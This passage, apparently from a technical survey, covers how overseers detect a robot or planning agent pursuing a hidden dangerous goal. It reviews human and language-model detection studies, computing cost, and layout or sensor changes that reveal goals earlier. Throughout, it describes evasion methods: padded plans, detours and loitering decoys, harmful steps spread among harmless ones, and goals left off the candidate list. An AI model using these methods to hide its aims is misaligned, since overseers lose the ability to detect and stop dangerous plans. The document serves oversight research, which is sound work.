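| Direct, dangerous | 92% | 81% | 16.2 | 2.5 | 14.7 |
| Ambiguous | 85% | 74% | 23.9 | 2.6 | 11.3 |
| Deceptive | 88% | 79% | 30.2 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| Loitering | 87% | 82% | 22.3 | 8.2 | 14.6 |

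Viewers flagged 88% of the deceptive plans and 92% of the direct dangerous ones, so the detours rarely prevented detection, though they delayed it from an average of 16 steps to 30. The deceptive agents spent much of that extra time on detours, and when viewers flagged them, they were only about three steps closer to a dangerous goal than the direct agents. This kind of delay would do little harm if an overseer could halt the robot at any moment. It is more worrying that viewers never stopped 21% of the deceptive plans and declared 12% of them safe, twice the share for direct dangerous plans.

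The false alarms would be a serious problem in a real hospital. Suppose 1 robot in 100 is heading for an MRI machine by a deceptive route and the rest are on direct, harmless trips. If guards stopped robots at the same rates as these viewers, only about 6% of the robots they stopped would be dangerous. But guards would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss more real cases than the viewers did, because they would seldom see sabotage. Four out of five videos in the study showed a dangerous plan, and the warning gave viewers another reason to expect one.

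Viewers waited longest between flagging an agent and stopping it when the agent loitered, for about a quarter of the plan on average. The wait varied widely between viewers. Masters and colleagues point out that once a deceptive or ambiguous agent is inside the radius of maximum probability, it heads for its target just as a direct one does, and the viewer soon has no doubt. A loitering agent stays near the target without going to it, so the viewer has reason to worry but no proof. Masters and colleagues add that a loitering robot could act as a decoy, holding an observer's attention while a second robot goes to the real target.

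The delivery setting is the closest of the three to a household or assembly task. Each package was harmless alone, but packages of all three colours at one destination could make an explosive. Viewers flagged agents after an average of 17 steps in this setting, 23 in the hospital and 28 in the warehouse, although the delivery plans were longer. They were also much more likely to flag a direct, harmless plan in the delivery setting than in the other two. The study had only about 30 such trials in each setting, so the size of this difference is very uncertain. Agents in the delivery network often had more than 15 possible actions at a time, while those in the other settings had at most five. Masters and colleagues suspect that viewers had too much to follow and stopped agents early as a precaution.

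In an earlier version of the delivery task, two packages of the same chemical were dangerous together. Viewers stopped the agent as soon as it picked up the second one, because that revealed its goal. The researchers changed the rule to make the task harder. People may therefore be much better at recognizing a harmful goal that requires one conspicuous step than one that requires several ordinary steps.

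All the viewers knew which goals were dangerous, so the study measured how well people notice an approach to a known danger. The viewers never had to name a goal or think of one that was missing from the list.

### What people read into a robot's movements

When people have to name the goal, many assume that the agent is moving efficiently, an assumption also built into the cost-based formulas. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, studied how a robot's movements can mislead people about where it is going. Their longer account, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), reports seven user studies. In one, 234 people each saw part of a video of a disc moving towards one of two goals, then guessed which. Paths that leaned towards the wrong goal misled far more people than a straight path did. Near the end of one such path, planned by the researchers' algorithm,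 65% of viewers identified the true goal.

Another study compared 313 people's guesses with the predictions of a cost-based formula much like the one with plain exponential weights. People were easier to mislead than the formula predicted when the disc leaned towards the wrong goal or stayed between the two. They were harder to mislead when it switched back and forth, although this result may depend on where the videos stopped. When the disc moved straight up the middle, the formula rated both goals as equally likely, but many viewers were very confident that it was heading for one of them. A guard's confidence may therefore be a poor measure of how much evidence the guard has.

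Dragan and colleagues also tested 120 viewers with a real robot arm that reached for one of two bottles. Those who guessed wrong reasoned that the arm's first movement would be inefficient if it were reaching for the other bottle. When the arm began to turn towards that other bottle, some thought of another reason for the turn, such as that the hand needed a better angle.

In a game against the robot, 12 people tried to grab the right bottle before it did. Seven thought the robot had misled them on purpose, three blamed the mechanics of its arm, and two thought a programmer had scripted the movement. With a padded plan, the two who suspected a programmer would be nearly right, because the plan's author is the deceiver. The three who blamed the mechanics mistook a deliberate detour for clumsiness, which is the error an overseer should worry about.

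People also consider how hard a goal is and how long the agent hesitates. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, studied this with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. Their 95 participants solved some puzzles themselves, then watched another player and rated which of two goals that player was pursuing. In some puzzles, one of the goals was impossible to reach.

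Actions had the largest effect. Before seeing any moves, people gave the achievable goal an average probability of 0.56. This rose to 0.81 when the player moved towards it and fell to 0.24 when the player moved towards the impossible goal. So people readily accepted that a player might be attempting an impossible goal if the moves suggested it.

Hesitation mattered less, and mainly when the moves fitted both goals. In puzzles with one easy goal and one hard goal, people initially gave the easy goal a probability of 0.69. This rose to 0.86 if the player made the key move quickly and to 0.75 after a long pause, since an easy goal should not need much thought. Hesitation is of little use for inferring the goal of a padded plan, because the plan's author did the thinking before the robot started. A pause is more likely to come from a slow controller than from a difficult choice of route.

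The preference for easy goals could help an author who is hiding something, because a nearby cover goal has an advantage before the robot moves. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky found that a simple rule closely matched people's expectations before any moves. Each goal's difficulty score is the length of its shortest plan plus 5, and its probability is inversely proportional to that score. If a charging point is 5 moves away and an MRI machine is 10, their scores are 10 and 15, so the charging point starts with a probability of 15/25 = 0.6. The rule comes from puzzles with nothing at stake, and a guard who has heard about sabotage might start from very different expectations.

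The researchers also compared several formal models with people's answers. The 2010 cost-difference method fitted those answers much worse than a model in which the player plans only a few steps ahead. Part of that gap came from the test's design, because many puzzles used moves that the 2010 method treats as uninformative. Even so, an observer who expects limited planning will probably predict human judgements better than one who expects perfect plans.

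People who have been warned can also be slow to correct a mistake. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the software recogniser had on average recovered from the deception three-quarters of the way through a route, but the human participants still rated at least one false destination above the true one. The participants were paid four dollars for about 12 minutes' work, so they had much less reason to be careful than a guard would.

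### Language models choosing among candidate goals

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) tested four language models on standard goal recognition benchmarks. Zero-shot means the models received no examples or training for the task. Each prompt contained the domain description, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The model had to give every goal a score, with the scores adding up to 1, then name the highest-scoring goal or goals and explain its answer.

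The problems came from four domains. Block stacking had about 20 candidate goals per problem and made up more than half of the set. A campus domain had two candidates, and two transport domains had about seven. The table compares the models' results with those of landmark scoring, averaged over all the problems. Spread is again the average number of goals returned.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions: accuracy | Spread | 50%: accuracy | Spread | All actions: accuracy | Spread |
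| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 1.3 | 69.0% | 1.1 | 98.8% | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 4.9 | 76.7% | 2.7 | 96.9% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 4.6 | 45.5% | 1.7 | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 4.1 | 36.4% | 2.0 | 44.8% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 0.1 | 6.8% | 0.1 | 24.5% | 0.3 |

With 10% of the actions shown, GPT-OSS included the correct goal in its answer much more often than landmark scoring did, but it returned nearly five goals per problem. If the credit for a correct answer is divided by the number of goals returned, GPT-OSS scored 28% and landmark scoring 39%, so an overseer who had to act on a single goal would have done better with landmark scoring. With all the actions shown, GPT-OSS scored slightly higher on this measure, 94% to 89%. Qwen often returned no answer.

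Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how well they keep track of what the actions have changed and adjust their scores to match. GPT-4o's accuracy was almost the same with all the actions as with a tenth of them. In one answer, it claimed that no candidate goal included a certain block when several did. In others, it identified relevant blocks in its explanation but didn't account for them in its scores. GPT-5.4 reasoned better about missing actions, but in one problem it got the final stack of ten blocks completely wrong despite having every action. GPT-OSS usually worked out which facts the observed actions had made true and compared them with each goal, though it sometimes mistook an intermediate state for the final one.

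GPT-4o used at least some of the evidence. Its spread fell from 4.1 to 1.8 while its accuracy stayed the same. Dropping goals at random would have lowered it.

The amount of reasoning before each answer may explain much of the difference between the models. GPT-OSS produced between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200. The required format put the scores before the explanation, so a model that did little hidden reasoning had to give its scores almost immediately. The researchers deliberately chose this order and left the opposite order for later work. The explanations are also weak evidence of how a model reached its scores, because it wrote them after scoring.

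An overseer could more easily avoid two other flaws. The prompt did not mention that actions might be missing from the record, and some models gave up when a recorded action was impossible after the previous one. This problem would not arise with a complete written plan. The models also gave less weight to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first. An overseer could shuffle the list, ask several times and average the scores.

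The test excluded noisy observations and used only actions from plans that ordinary planners had written, so it doesn't show how well language models cope with padding. The scores probably underestimate what an overseer could get from a language model now, because stronger models have since appeared.

### Language models judging whether a plan is dangerous

Detecting a hazard is a different task from inferring a hidden goal. If a robot pours bleach into a cup and then serves coffee in it, the plan is dangerous whatever its author wanted, so a judge can reject it without inferring the goal. In the linen plan, unlocking the store-room hurts nobody at the time and matters only because of what someone may want to do next.

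An experiment on hazards comes closest to testing padded robot plans. Altaweel and colleagues began with 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviour, such as pouring detergent into a coffee maker. In the easy cases, the harmful actions came together at the start or end of the plan. In the hard cases, at least five harmless actions separated the harmful ones. The rest of each plan served an ordinary task, much as padding serves a cover goal.

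Six language models labelled each plan malicious or benign. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious plans that the model flagged. The table shows results for three models, first when they read the whole plan at once and then when they judged one action at a time.

| Model | Whole plan: precision | Recall | One action at a time: precision | Recall |
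| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 94% | 81% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 86% | 75% | 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% | 96% | 69% | 95% |

Judging one action at a time caught no more malicious plans than judging the whole plan, and it produced many more false alarms. The models flagged robots for walking towards a rubbish bin, for switching on one light after switching off another, and for throwing away clean towels. Honest plans often contain surplus or wasteful actions like these, and reading the whole plan can show that they lead to nothing harmful.

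The other three models had lower recall when they read whole plans: 79% for Llama 3.3, 53% for Mixtral and 51% for Phi-4. They missed more when the harmful actions were further apart, so spreading harmful steps among harmless ones works against weaker judges. Removing irrelevant objects from the description and judging one action at a time both helped these models.

All six models had the most trouble with plans that threw away something important, such as keys or a phone. Putting a phone in a bin is physically harmless and is wrong only because the owner wants to keep the phone. This category may have been the hardest because it comes closest to requiring the models to judge a purpose.

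Other tests require the model to infer less. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) asked nine models whether a single household action was safe in a described room. Wiping a stove burner, for example, is safe only if the burner is cold. The best model, Qwen3-32B, was right 93% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro identified 99% of the unsafe actions but also rejected 23% of the safe ones. When the models had to write safe plans for whole tasks, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 78% of cases and every other model in less than 65%.

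Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, also asked models to write safe plans. Of the 23 models tested, the best at planning failed to find a workable plan in only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. Adding 2 to 64 irrelevant actions to those available in a task made a group of seven models worse at avoiding danger. This suggests that irrelevant actions distract models from hazards, although having them as options is different from having them as padding in a finished plan.

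Privacy violations and breaches of social norms were especially hard for the models. These categories made up 43% of the tasks in which every model in the panel failed to avoid the danger, compared with 16% of those in which no model failed. An overseer should therefore not rely on a model to object when a robot with a camera stops to look at a noticeboard full of patients' names.

### Language models comparing a plan with its stated purpose

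In some tests, researchers tell the model what the plan is for and ask which actions don't belong. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, used records of people controlling a simulated household robot, which contain many natural mistakes, such as picking up a remote control during a cooking task. In a single reading, four language models found between 68% and 80% of the surplus or missing actions, while a set of fixed rules found 22%. Between 85% and 100% of the actions the models flagged were real errors.

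These are good results for models that had no formal description of the domain, which exact action elimination requires. But the models missed some inefficiencies that are visible only in the wider context, such as picking up an object long before using it. They also wrongly flagged some necessary preparations. The mistakes in the plans were also accidental, whereas an author hiding a goal can choose padding that looks useful.

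How much of the plan a model receives at once may also matter. The checker in *VerifyLLM* typically checks each action alongside the five actions before it and the five after it, plus facts from a formal description of the task. In the hard cases from Altaweel and colleagues, consecutive harmful steps are at least six places apart, so the window around one harmful step would never contain another. Nobody has tested the checker on those plans, and the formal description might make up for some of the lost context.

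A language model can classify requests to a software agent much more accurately when it has a written description of the agent's purpose. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a profile of each agent's role, permitted tasks, tools and limits. The model then sorted requests into four groups: legitimate, outside the agent's role, deliberate misuse, and attack. Its average F1 score was 79% with the profile and 45% with the agent's raw configuration. For requests outside the agent's role, which contain no sign of an attack, the score rose from 8% to 76%.

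They also tested the profile on more than 10,000 records of what agents had done. Given one record of a successful attack and one without, the detector would rank the attack as more suspicious about 95% of the time, compared with 84% without information about the agent's purpose. A hospital could write a similar profile for a linen robot, so that unlocking a store-room would stand out even though it is physically safe. The hospital must write the profile itself, because a plan's author could add a duty that excuses the unlocking.

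No published test appears to have asked a language model to pick the true goal of a deliberately padded robot plan from a list of candidates. Altaweel and colleagues mixed harmful steps with harmless ones but didn't give the models a list of goals. Gusmão and colleagues provided lists but used no padding. People have been tested on deliberate detours only when judging where a disc, a robot arm or a traveller was heading, and they never saw a complete written plan.

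## Computational cost in theory and in measured time

In published tests, recognisers have taken from a few hundredths of a second to more than three hours to reach an answer, so only some are fast enough for an overseer watching a robot live.

### Why recognition can be as hard as planning

Complexity theory groups problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as the input grows. Three classes matter here:

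- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

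Classical planning is PSPACE-complete. It is hard because a short description can stand for an enormous number of states. Thirty true-or-false facts allow about a billion states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. Meneguzzi and colleagues prove that finding the goals with the smallest cost difference is also PSPACE-complete. This is no harder than planning because compiling the observations turns each cost into an ordinary planning problem, and no easier because one of the two costs is that of the best plan for the goal.

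These results describe the worst case, and many real problems are far from it. A map has only as many states as squares, so a shortest-path algorithm finds the best routes in polynomial time. Removing as many redundant actions as possible from a plan is also hard in theory, but exact methods did so for nearly all the long plans in the tests described earlier.

### What the deceiver has to compute

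Creating a padded plan also takes computation. Kulkarni and colleagues asked how hard it is to decide whether a k-ambiguous plan exists when the observer's sensors miss part of what happens. They give a proof that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which would make it harder than ordinary planning.

One half of the proof shows that exponential memory is enough. A belief state can be any set of states, so 5 facts give 32 states and about 4.3 billion belief states. A plan never has to repeat a belief state, so a program can guess the plan one action at a time while storing only the current belief state and a step counter.

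The other half is a reduction, which translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one. The known problem is blind planning, in which a planner chooses actions to reach a goal from an uncertain starting state without observing anything along the way. Kulkarni and colleagues set k to 1 and give their observer no observations, so that the observer's belief state changes just as the blind planner's does. If the translation is right, any method for finding ambiguous plans would also solve blind planning, which is EXPSPACE-complete.

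The translation seems to have a gap, though, because a blind planner needs the goal to hold in every state that is still possible, while a k-ambiguous plan needs each of its k goals to hold in at least one. A program could therefore follow k runs in parallel, one ending in each goal, and check that they all produce the same signals. It would store only k states at a time, which puts the problem in PSPACE, like ordinary planning. The stronger result suits the paper's opposite task, finding plans that reveal a goal, because an observer can rule out a goal only if it fails in every possible state.

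An overseer should not count on this kind of hardness. A worst-case result shows that some problems are extremely hard, but a deceiver needs only one plan that works, can spend weeks looking for it, and can switch from a difficult building to an easier one. When Kulkarni and colleagues required five possible goals, their program took an average of 32 seconds in block stacking, 38 in a storage domain and 56 in a domain where a robot carries objects between rooms. They used a Xeon E5-2643 v3 processor and small problems, with at most 43 facts and 96 actions. They ran only the first and simplest stage of their search, which was enough for most problems. Plans that revealed the goal were often harder to find, and 3 of the 15 block-stacking problems had no such plan.

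### Doing the work in advance

An overseer can also calculate the posterior for every position before the robot moves, because the position-only formula uses only the length of the shortest path from each square to each candidate goal. On a map, one shortest-path search outwards from each goal gives these lengths for every square. A floor with 10,000 squares and 20 candidate goals takes 20 searches and a table of 200,000 lengths. Each move then takes 20 look-ups, however long the robot has been moving. If someone locks a door, the overseer has to repeat the searches.

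Landmarks allow similar preparation for tasks with objects. Finding every landmark is PSPACE-complete, so Pereira and colleagues use an algorithm that works on a simplified problem in which actions never make a fact false. To test whether a fact is a landmark, the algorithm removes every action that achieves it and checks whether the goal is still reachable. If the goal is unreachable, every plan for the original problem must achieve that fact, so the fact is a landmark. Each check takes polynomial time.

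Once the landmarks are available, scoring time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of landmarks per goal times the number of observations. With 20 goals and 16 landmarks each, a new action requires about 320 comparisons, which is trivial for a computer.

Landmark extraction can still be slow. *Leveraging Planning Landmarks for Hybrid Online Goal Recognition* (2023) reports an average extraction time of 169.5 seconds on data from people cooking, after which the recogniser ran in nearly real time. The paper gives its running times per candidate goal. If that average is also per goal, extraction for 20 goals would take almost an hour.

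The linear programs of Meneguzzi and colleagues also save time, because their method solves two of them per goal, each in polynomial time, instead of the two full planning problems that the 2010 method needs. Their method is less accurate, however, because subtracting one lower bound from another can make the cost difference too large or too small.

A learned recogniser does most of its computation during training. In *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025) train neural networks in simulation to pursue each candidate goal, then measure how far the observed actions are from what each network would do. Training took an average of 13.5 minutes on a server with a Tesla K40 graphics card. Recognition took about 0.12 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for a method that calls a planner. An older learned method that stores a value for every state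 and action recognised goals just as quickly, but took more than 18 hours to train.

*Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap in running time. On maps from the game StarCraft with seven candidate goals, a recogniser that replanned after every observation took about 12,000 seconds per route. The paper's method took about 330 seconds to prepare sample routes to each goal, and then 0.03 seconds to compare an observed route with them. Both ran on a 2.2 GHz processor with 24 cores. A more accurate version, which stretches or compresses the observed route to line it up with the samples, took 20.5 seconds.

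That speed depends on knowing beforehand what a trip to each goal looks like. The sample routes are close to the shortest ones, so a heavily padded route may resemble none of them. A planner is slower partly because it calculates the cost of the actions the robot has actually taken.

### Twenty candidate goals, one action at a time

If an overseer has 20 candidate goals and makes the robot wait for a judgement after each action, the 2010 method requires solving 40 planning problems for each judgement.

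Ramírez and Geffner measured running time on Block Words, which has 20 candidate words, using a 2.33 GHz Xeon machine with 8 GB of memory. The optimal planner took 1,184 seconds per recognition problem when the record held 10% of the actions, and 2,100 seconds when it held them all. The greedy planner took about 53 seconds throughout, but was much less accurate. As a compromise, they also let the planner keep improving its plans for up to 240 seconds, which was as accurate as optimal planning when the record held 30% or more of the actions.

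The number of goals does not predict these times well. With complete records, the optimal planner took 488 seconds in a kitchen domain with three goals and 179 seconds in the hacking domain with 15.

Gusmão and colleagues also timed landmark scoring and the language models in their tests. Averaged over four domains, landmark scoring took about 3 seconds, GPT-5.4 about 16 and GPT-OSS-20B between 98 and 134. GPT-5.4 ran on OpenAI's servers and cost about two cents per problem. GPT-OSS-20B ran locally on an RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 graphics card with 11 GB of memory, so it would probably run much faster on a newer card.

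The table uses the block-stacking results where they exist. The last column gives the time for one judgement multiplied by 14, roughly the length of a full plan in the 2026 problems.

| Recogniser | Year and hardware | Candidate goals | One judgement | 14 judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal planner | 2010, 2.33 GHz Xeon | 20 | 1,184 to 2,100 s | 5 to 8 hours |
| Greedy planner | 2010, 2.33 GHz Xeon | 20 | 53 s | 12 minutes |
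| GPT-OSS-20B | 2026, RTX 2080 Ti | 20 | 121 to 201 s | 28 to 47 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026, OpenAI's servers | 20 | 16 to 18 s | 4 minutes |
| Landmark scoring | 2026, 2 GHz Xeon | 20 | 1.7 to 2.9 s | 24 to 41 seconds |
| Learned recogniser | 2025, server with Tesla K40 | 2 or 3 | 0.12 s | 2 seconds |

The first rows of the table were timed on hardware sixteen years older than the later rows, so the table makes planners look slower than they are today. The 40 planning problems are also independent, so an overseer could run them on 40 processors at once, but would still have to wait for the slowest one. The average problem took the greedy planner 1.3 seconds and the optimal planner up to 53 seconds.

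The landmark row probably overstates the overseer's wait, because it was calculated as if the overseer starts afresh after each action. In block stacking, landmark scoring took less time with complete records than with short ones, so comparing observations with landmarks can't take up most of the time. An overseer who kept the extracted landmarks would wait about 3 seconds at the start and almost no time after that.

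Landmark scoring and the learned recogniser are fast enough to use live on a robot that takes several seconds over each action. GPT-5.4 would noticeably slow the robot, and optimal planning is far too slow on the 2010 figures. The system could sensibly score landmarks after every action and call a slower recogniser only when the ranking changes or the robot approaches something dangerous.

An overseer who has the complete written plan needs to make only one judgement before the robot starts, so half an hour of optimal planning may be acceptable, at least for a job submitted the day before.

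### Longer plans and longer lists of goals

Padding adds the most computation when the overseer has to plan to make each judgement. If an author adds 20 surplus actions and the overseer judges each one, the 2010 method must solve 800 more planning problems. Each problem must also account for a longer record of actions, though this doesn't always make it slower to solve. In the package-delivery domain, the optimal planner's time fell from 1,072 seconds with 30% of the actions shown to 525 seconds with all of them, probably because the observed actions left fewer plans to search.

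An overseer who knows the full state after each action can roughly halve the work by using the position-only formula. This formula requires solving one planning problem per goal at the start and one per goal after each action. For 20 goals and 14 actions, that is 300 problems instead of 560.

The other methods handle padding more easily. Twenty surplus actions add about 6,400 landmark comparisons, which is still negligible. They also add about 250 tokens to a language model's prompt, judging by how prompts grew in the tests by Gusmão and colleagues. GPT-5.4 took about as long on long records as on short ones, but judging the surplus actions one by one would take it another five or six minutes and cost about 40 cents.

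If the overseer lets the robot carry on whenever the recogniser runs out of time, plan authors have a reason to write very long plans. Making the robot wait or limiting plan length is safer.

For planners and landmark scoring, computing time grows in proportion to the number of goals, so 40 goals take about twice as long as 20. For the learned recogniser, the added time is mainly training time, because Nageris and colleagues need new networks for each goal. If the 13.5 minutes they report is the time for one goal, 20 goals would take four and a half hours. An overseer who thinks of a new goal while the robot is moving could run a planner on it immediately, but the learned recogniser would first need new networks.

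The list of candidate goals can grow much faster than the number of facts an overseer worries about. If the author might want any combination of 20 facts, such as which doors are open and where certain objects are, there are more than a million candidate goals, and the 2010 method would have to solve over two million planning problems for each judgement. Landmark scoring could avoid this by scoring each fact separately. The overseer could extract landmarks for the 20 facts and watch which facts the robot is getting closer to, without listing the combinations.

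## Studies that change the setting so that goals show earlier

No recogniser can tell two goals apart while the robot's moves fit both. An overseer who controls the building, the sensors or the rules for submitting plans can change the setting so that the moves rule out one goal sooner.

### How long a goal can stay hidden

Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced the study of such changes in *Goal Recognition Design* (2014). They measure a setting by its worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of actions an agent can take before its goal must become clear. The basic version assumes that agents follow optimal plans and that the observer sees every action. Worst-case distinctiveness is then the length of the longest non-distinctive sequence, meaning a sequence of actions that could begin an optimal plan for two or more candidate goals.

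On the hospital floor, a robot going straight down could be heading for either the restricted machine H or the charging point B for its first six moves. Its seventh move has to be a turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 6.

A simple way to calculate this number is to extend sequences one action at a time and drop each one as soon as it fits only one goal. That takes many planning runs. A faster method, latest-split, needs only one planning problem for each pair of goals. In that problem, two agents start in the same place, one bound for H and the other for B, and can move together until they split. Each shared move carries a slightly smaller penalty, so the joint plan with the lowest total penalty keeps them together for as long as possible.

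The discount must be too small to make a wasted move worthwhile. Suppose each shared move takes 0.05 off the total. Two separate trips of 10 moves total 20, and splitting after six shared moves lowers this to 19.7. If the agents took two extra moves together, the total would rise to 23.6, so the planner splits them after six. Twenty candidate goals make 190 pairs, and the result comes from the pair that stays together longest.

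In the 2014 tests, latest-split averaged 0.4 seconds on grid navigation and 1.9 seconds on block stacking, compared with 20.3 and 45.6 seconds for the simpler search. An overseer runs the search once, before any robot moves.

### Removing actions without lengthening honest trips

Keren and colleagues then look for the smallest set of actions they can remove to lower worst-case distinctiveness as far as possible without lengthening the shortest plan for any candidate goal. On the hospital floor, one barrier between (4,6) and (4,5) is enough. Every shortest route to H now starts with a step left, and every shortest route to B starts with a step right. Both trips still take 10 moves, but an observer can tell the goal from the first move, so worst-case distinctiveness falls from 6 to 0.

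The search for actions to remove can skip most actions. Two plans, one for each goal in the worst pair, determine the current value. Removing an action that neither plan uses leaves both plans available, so it can't improve that value. With this shortcut, the search finished 95% of the grid navigation problems within 30 minutes each, compared with 9% for a search that tried every combination.

Few settings improved as much as the hospital floor. The faster search found a reduction in 47% of problems on a grid with keys, 21% of grid navigation problems and 9% of block-stacking problems. These reductions averaged between 3 and 4 steps on the two kinds of grid and 1 step in block stacking.

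### Robots that waste a few moves

The single barrier fails if the robot can waste two moves. The robot steps left, down and right to get around the barrier to (4,5), then continues down to (4,0). After these eight moves, it is four moves from either goal, so it can still reach either in 12. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, describe the same failure in an airport hall with two gates. One barrier lowers worst-case distinctiveness from 4 to 0 for passengers who waste no steps, but has no effect on passengers who can waste two.

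A short calculation shows what a barrier must do to work against padding. Suppose a trip to either goal may take up to 10 + b moves, where b is the number of surplus moves the overseer permits. If the goal is still unclear after k moves, the robot must be able to reach each goal in the remaining 10 + b − k. Those two remaining trips together cannot be shorter than the distance d between the goals, so

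2(10 + b − k) ≥ d, which gives k ≤ 10 + b − d/2

On the open floor, the trip between H and B has length d = 8, so the goal can stay hidden for at most 6 + b moves. A barrier lowers this limit only if it increases d. A wall between columns 3 and 4, from row 0 to row 5, raises d to 20 without lengthening the trip from the start to H or to B, which lowers the limit to b moves.

Another option is to add a precondition to an action, which Keren and colleagues call action conditioning. In their airport example, passengers must collect a key on the way to one of the gates. In the hospital, a robot might have to check in at (8,6) before it can charge. That square is on a shortest route from the start to B, so the trip still takes 10 moves.

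| Change to the hospital floor | No surplus moves | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| One barrier below the start | 0 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Wall of six barriers | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Check-in at (8,6) before charging | 0 | 2 | 4 | 14 |

The check-in does as well as the wall until the robot has eight surplus moves, enough to check in and still go to H. The wall also makes the trip between H and B 12 moves longer. This can happen because the requirement to leave optimal costs unchanged covers only trips from the starting state to listed goals. An overseer should therefore check the building's other routine journeys before putting up a wall.

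The 2019 tests show how much a few surplus actions can matter. The table gives the average worst-case distinctiveness when the observer sees everything. The Depots domain involves moving goods in warehouses.

| Domain | No surplus actions | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid navigation | 10.1 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Block stacking | 7.0 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Campus | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
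| Intrusion | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Depots | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.5 |

On a grid, wasted moves come in pairs, so allowing an agent just one doesn't help it hide its goal. In the Depots planning domain, an efficient agent reveals its goal almost at once, but an agent with three surplus actions can hide it for about seven actions longer. An overseer who tolerates a little waste in Depots loses most of the benefit of a layout designed to reveal goals early.

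Keren and colleagues report reductions in worst-case distinctiveness only for perfectly efficient agents. With up to four changes, they lowered it in 82% of grid navigation problems, but the average over all the problems fell by only 1.3, from 10.1. In the intrusion domain, no change to the available actions helped. Others have tried to drop the assumption of perfect efficiency. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh, 2022) allows for imperfect agents whose actions have uncertain outcomes. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) uses machine learning and includes tests with people.

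The 2019 paper assumes that agents ignore the observer, but its limit covers every plan within the permitted waste, including any that an adversary chooses after studying the layout. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, from 2015, explicitly includes agents that waste steps on purpose. Such an agent follows an optimal path to another goal for as long as its surplus moves allow. With two surplus moves on the open hospital floor, it could make seven optimal moves towards B before turning back to H.

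This is a stronger assurance than a good score against a particular deceiver, but it holds only if the true goal is on the list and the overseer enforces the limit on surplus moves. It also applies only to the set of goals that remain possible, not to the ranking from the 2010 cost-difference formula, which can put one goal first and later another. An adversary could respond by choosing a goal that the designer left out. In the game that Ang and colleagues studied, the observer's score rose even though the adversary could respond to changes in the map, but the targets there also came from a known list.

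### Placing sensors where actions are hidden

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016), in *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions*, show how much hiding some actions can delay goal recognition. A truck has two possible delivery goals, and both require it to load package 1 first. When the observer sees every action, the second one reveals the goal, so worst-case distinctiveness is 1. If a roof hides the loading and unloading, the observer sees only the truck's journeys, which are the same for both goals until the truck has completed one of the goals. Worst-case distinctiveness then rises to 8. Only one of the goals requires the truck to load package 2 at the start, so a single sensor on that package brings worst-case distinctiveness back to 1.

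In the 2019 intrusion problems with some actions hidden, blocking or reordering actions achieved nothing, but adding up to four sensors lowered average worst-case distinctiveness by 1.7 from 3.5. Sensors don't lengthen honest trips, though they may intrude on privacy. The calculation takes longer with imperfect sensors. In block stacking, it averaged 3.8 seconds with a full view and 160 seconds with the noisiest sensors.

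These results also depend on a complete list of goals, and the tests did not include an adversary who could look for the remaining blind spots. An accurate written plan includes the loading steps whether or not a sensor can detect them, so sensors are mainly useful for checking that the robot follows the plan.

### Observers that act to learn more

In active goal recognition, the observer chooses its own actions to gain information, for example by moving to a better viewpoint. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier approaches. Amato and Baisero (2019) gave the observer its own task to balance against learning about the other agent. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of choosing actions when the true state is hidden, and designed its rewards by hand. Shvo and McIlraith (2020) used landmarks to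 plan which observations to collect, and ruled out goals instead of giving them probabilities.

The value of an observation depends on how well it separates the goals. Suppose the overseer has one camera for the hospital floor, and robots choose among the shortest routes at random. A camera at (4,3) would record one in six of the robots bound for each goal, H or B, so a sighting would not help tell the goals apart. A camera at (2,2) would record 43% of the robots bound for H and none bound for B, so a sighting would identify the goal as H. If the robot never appeared there, the probability of H would fall from 0.5 to 0.36.

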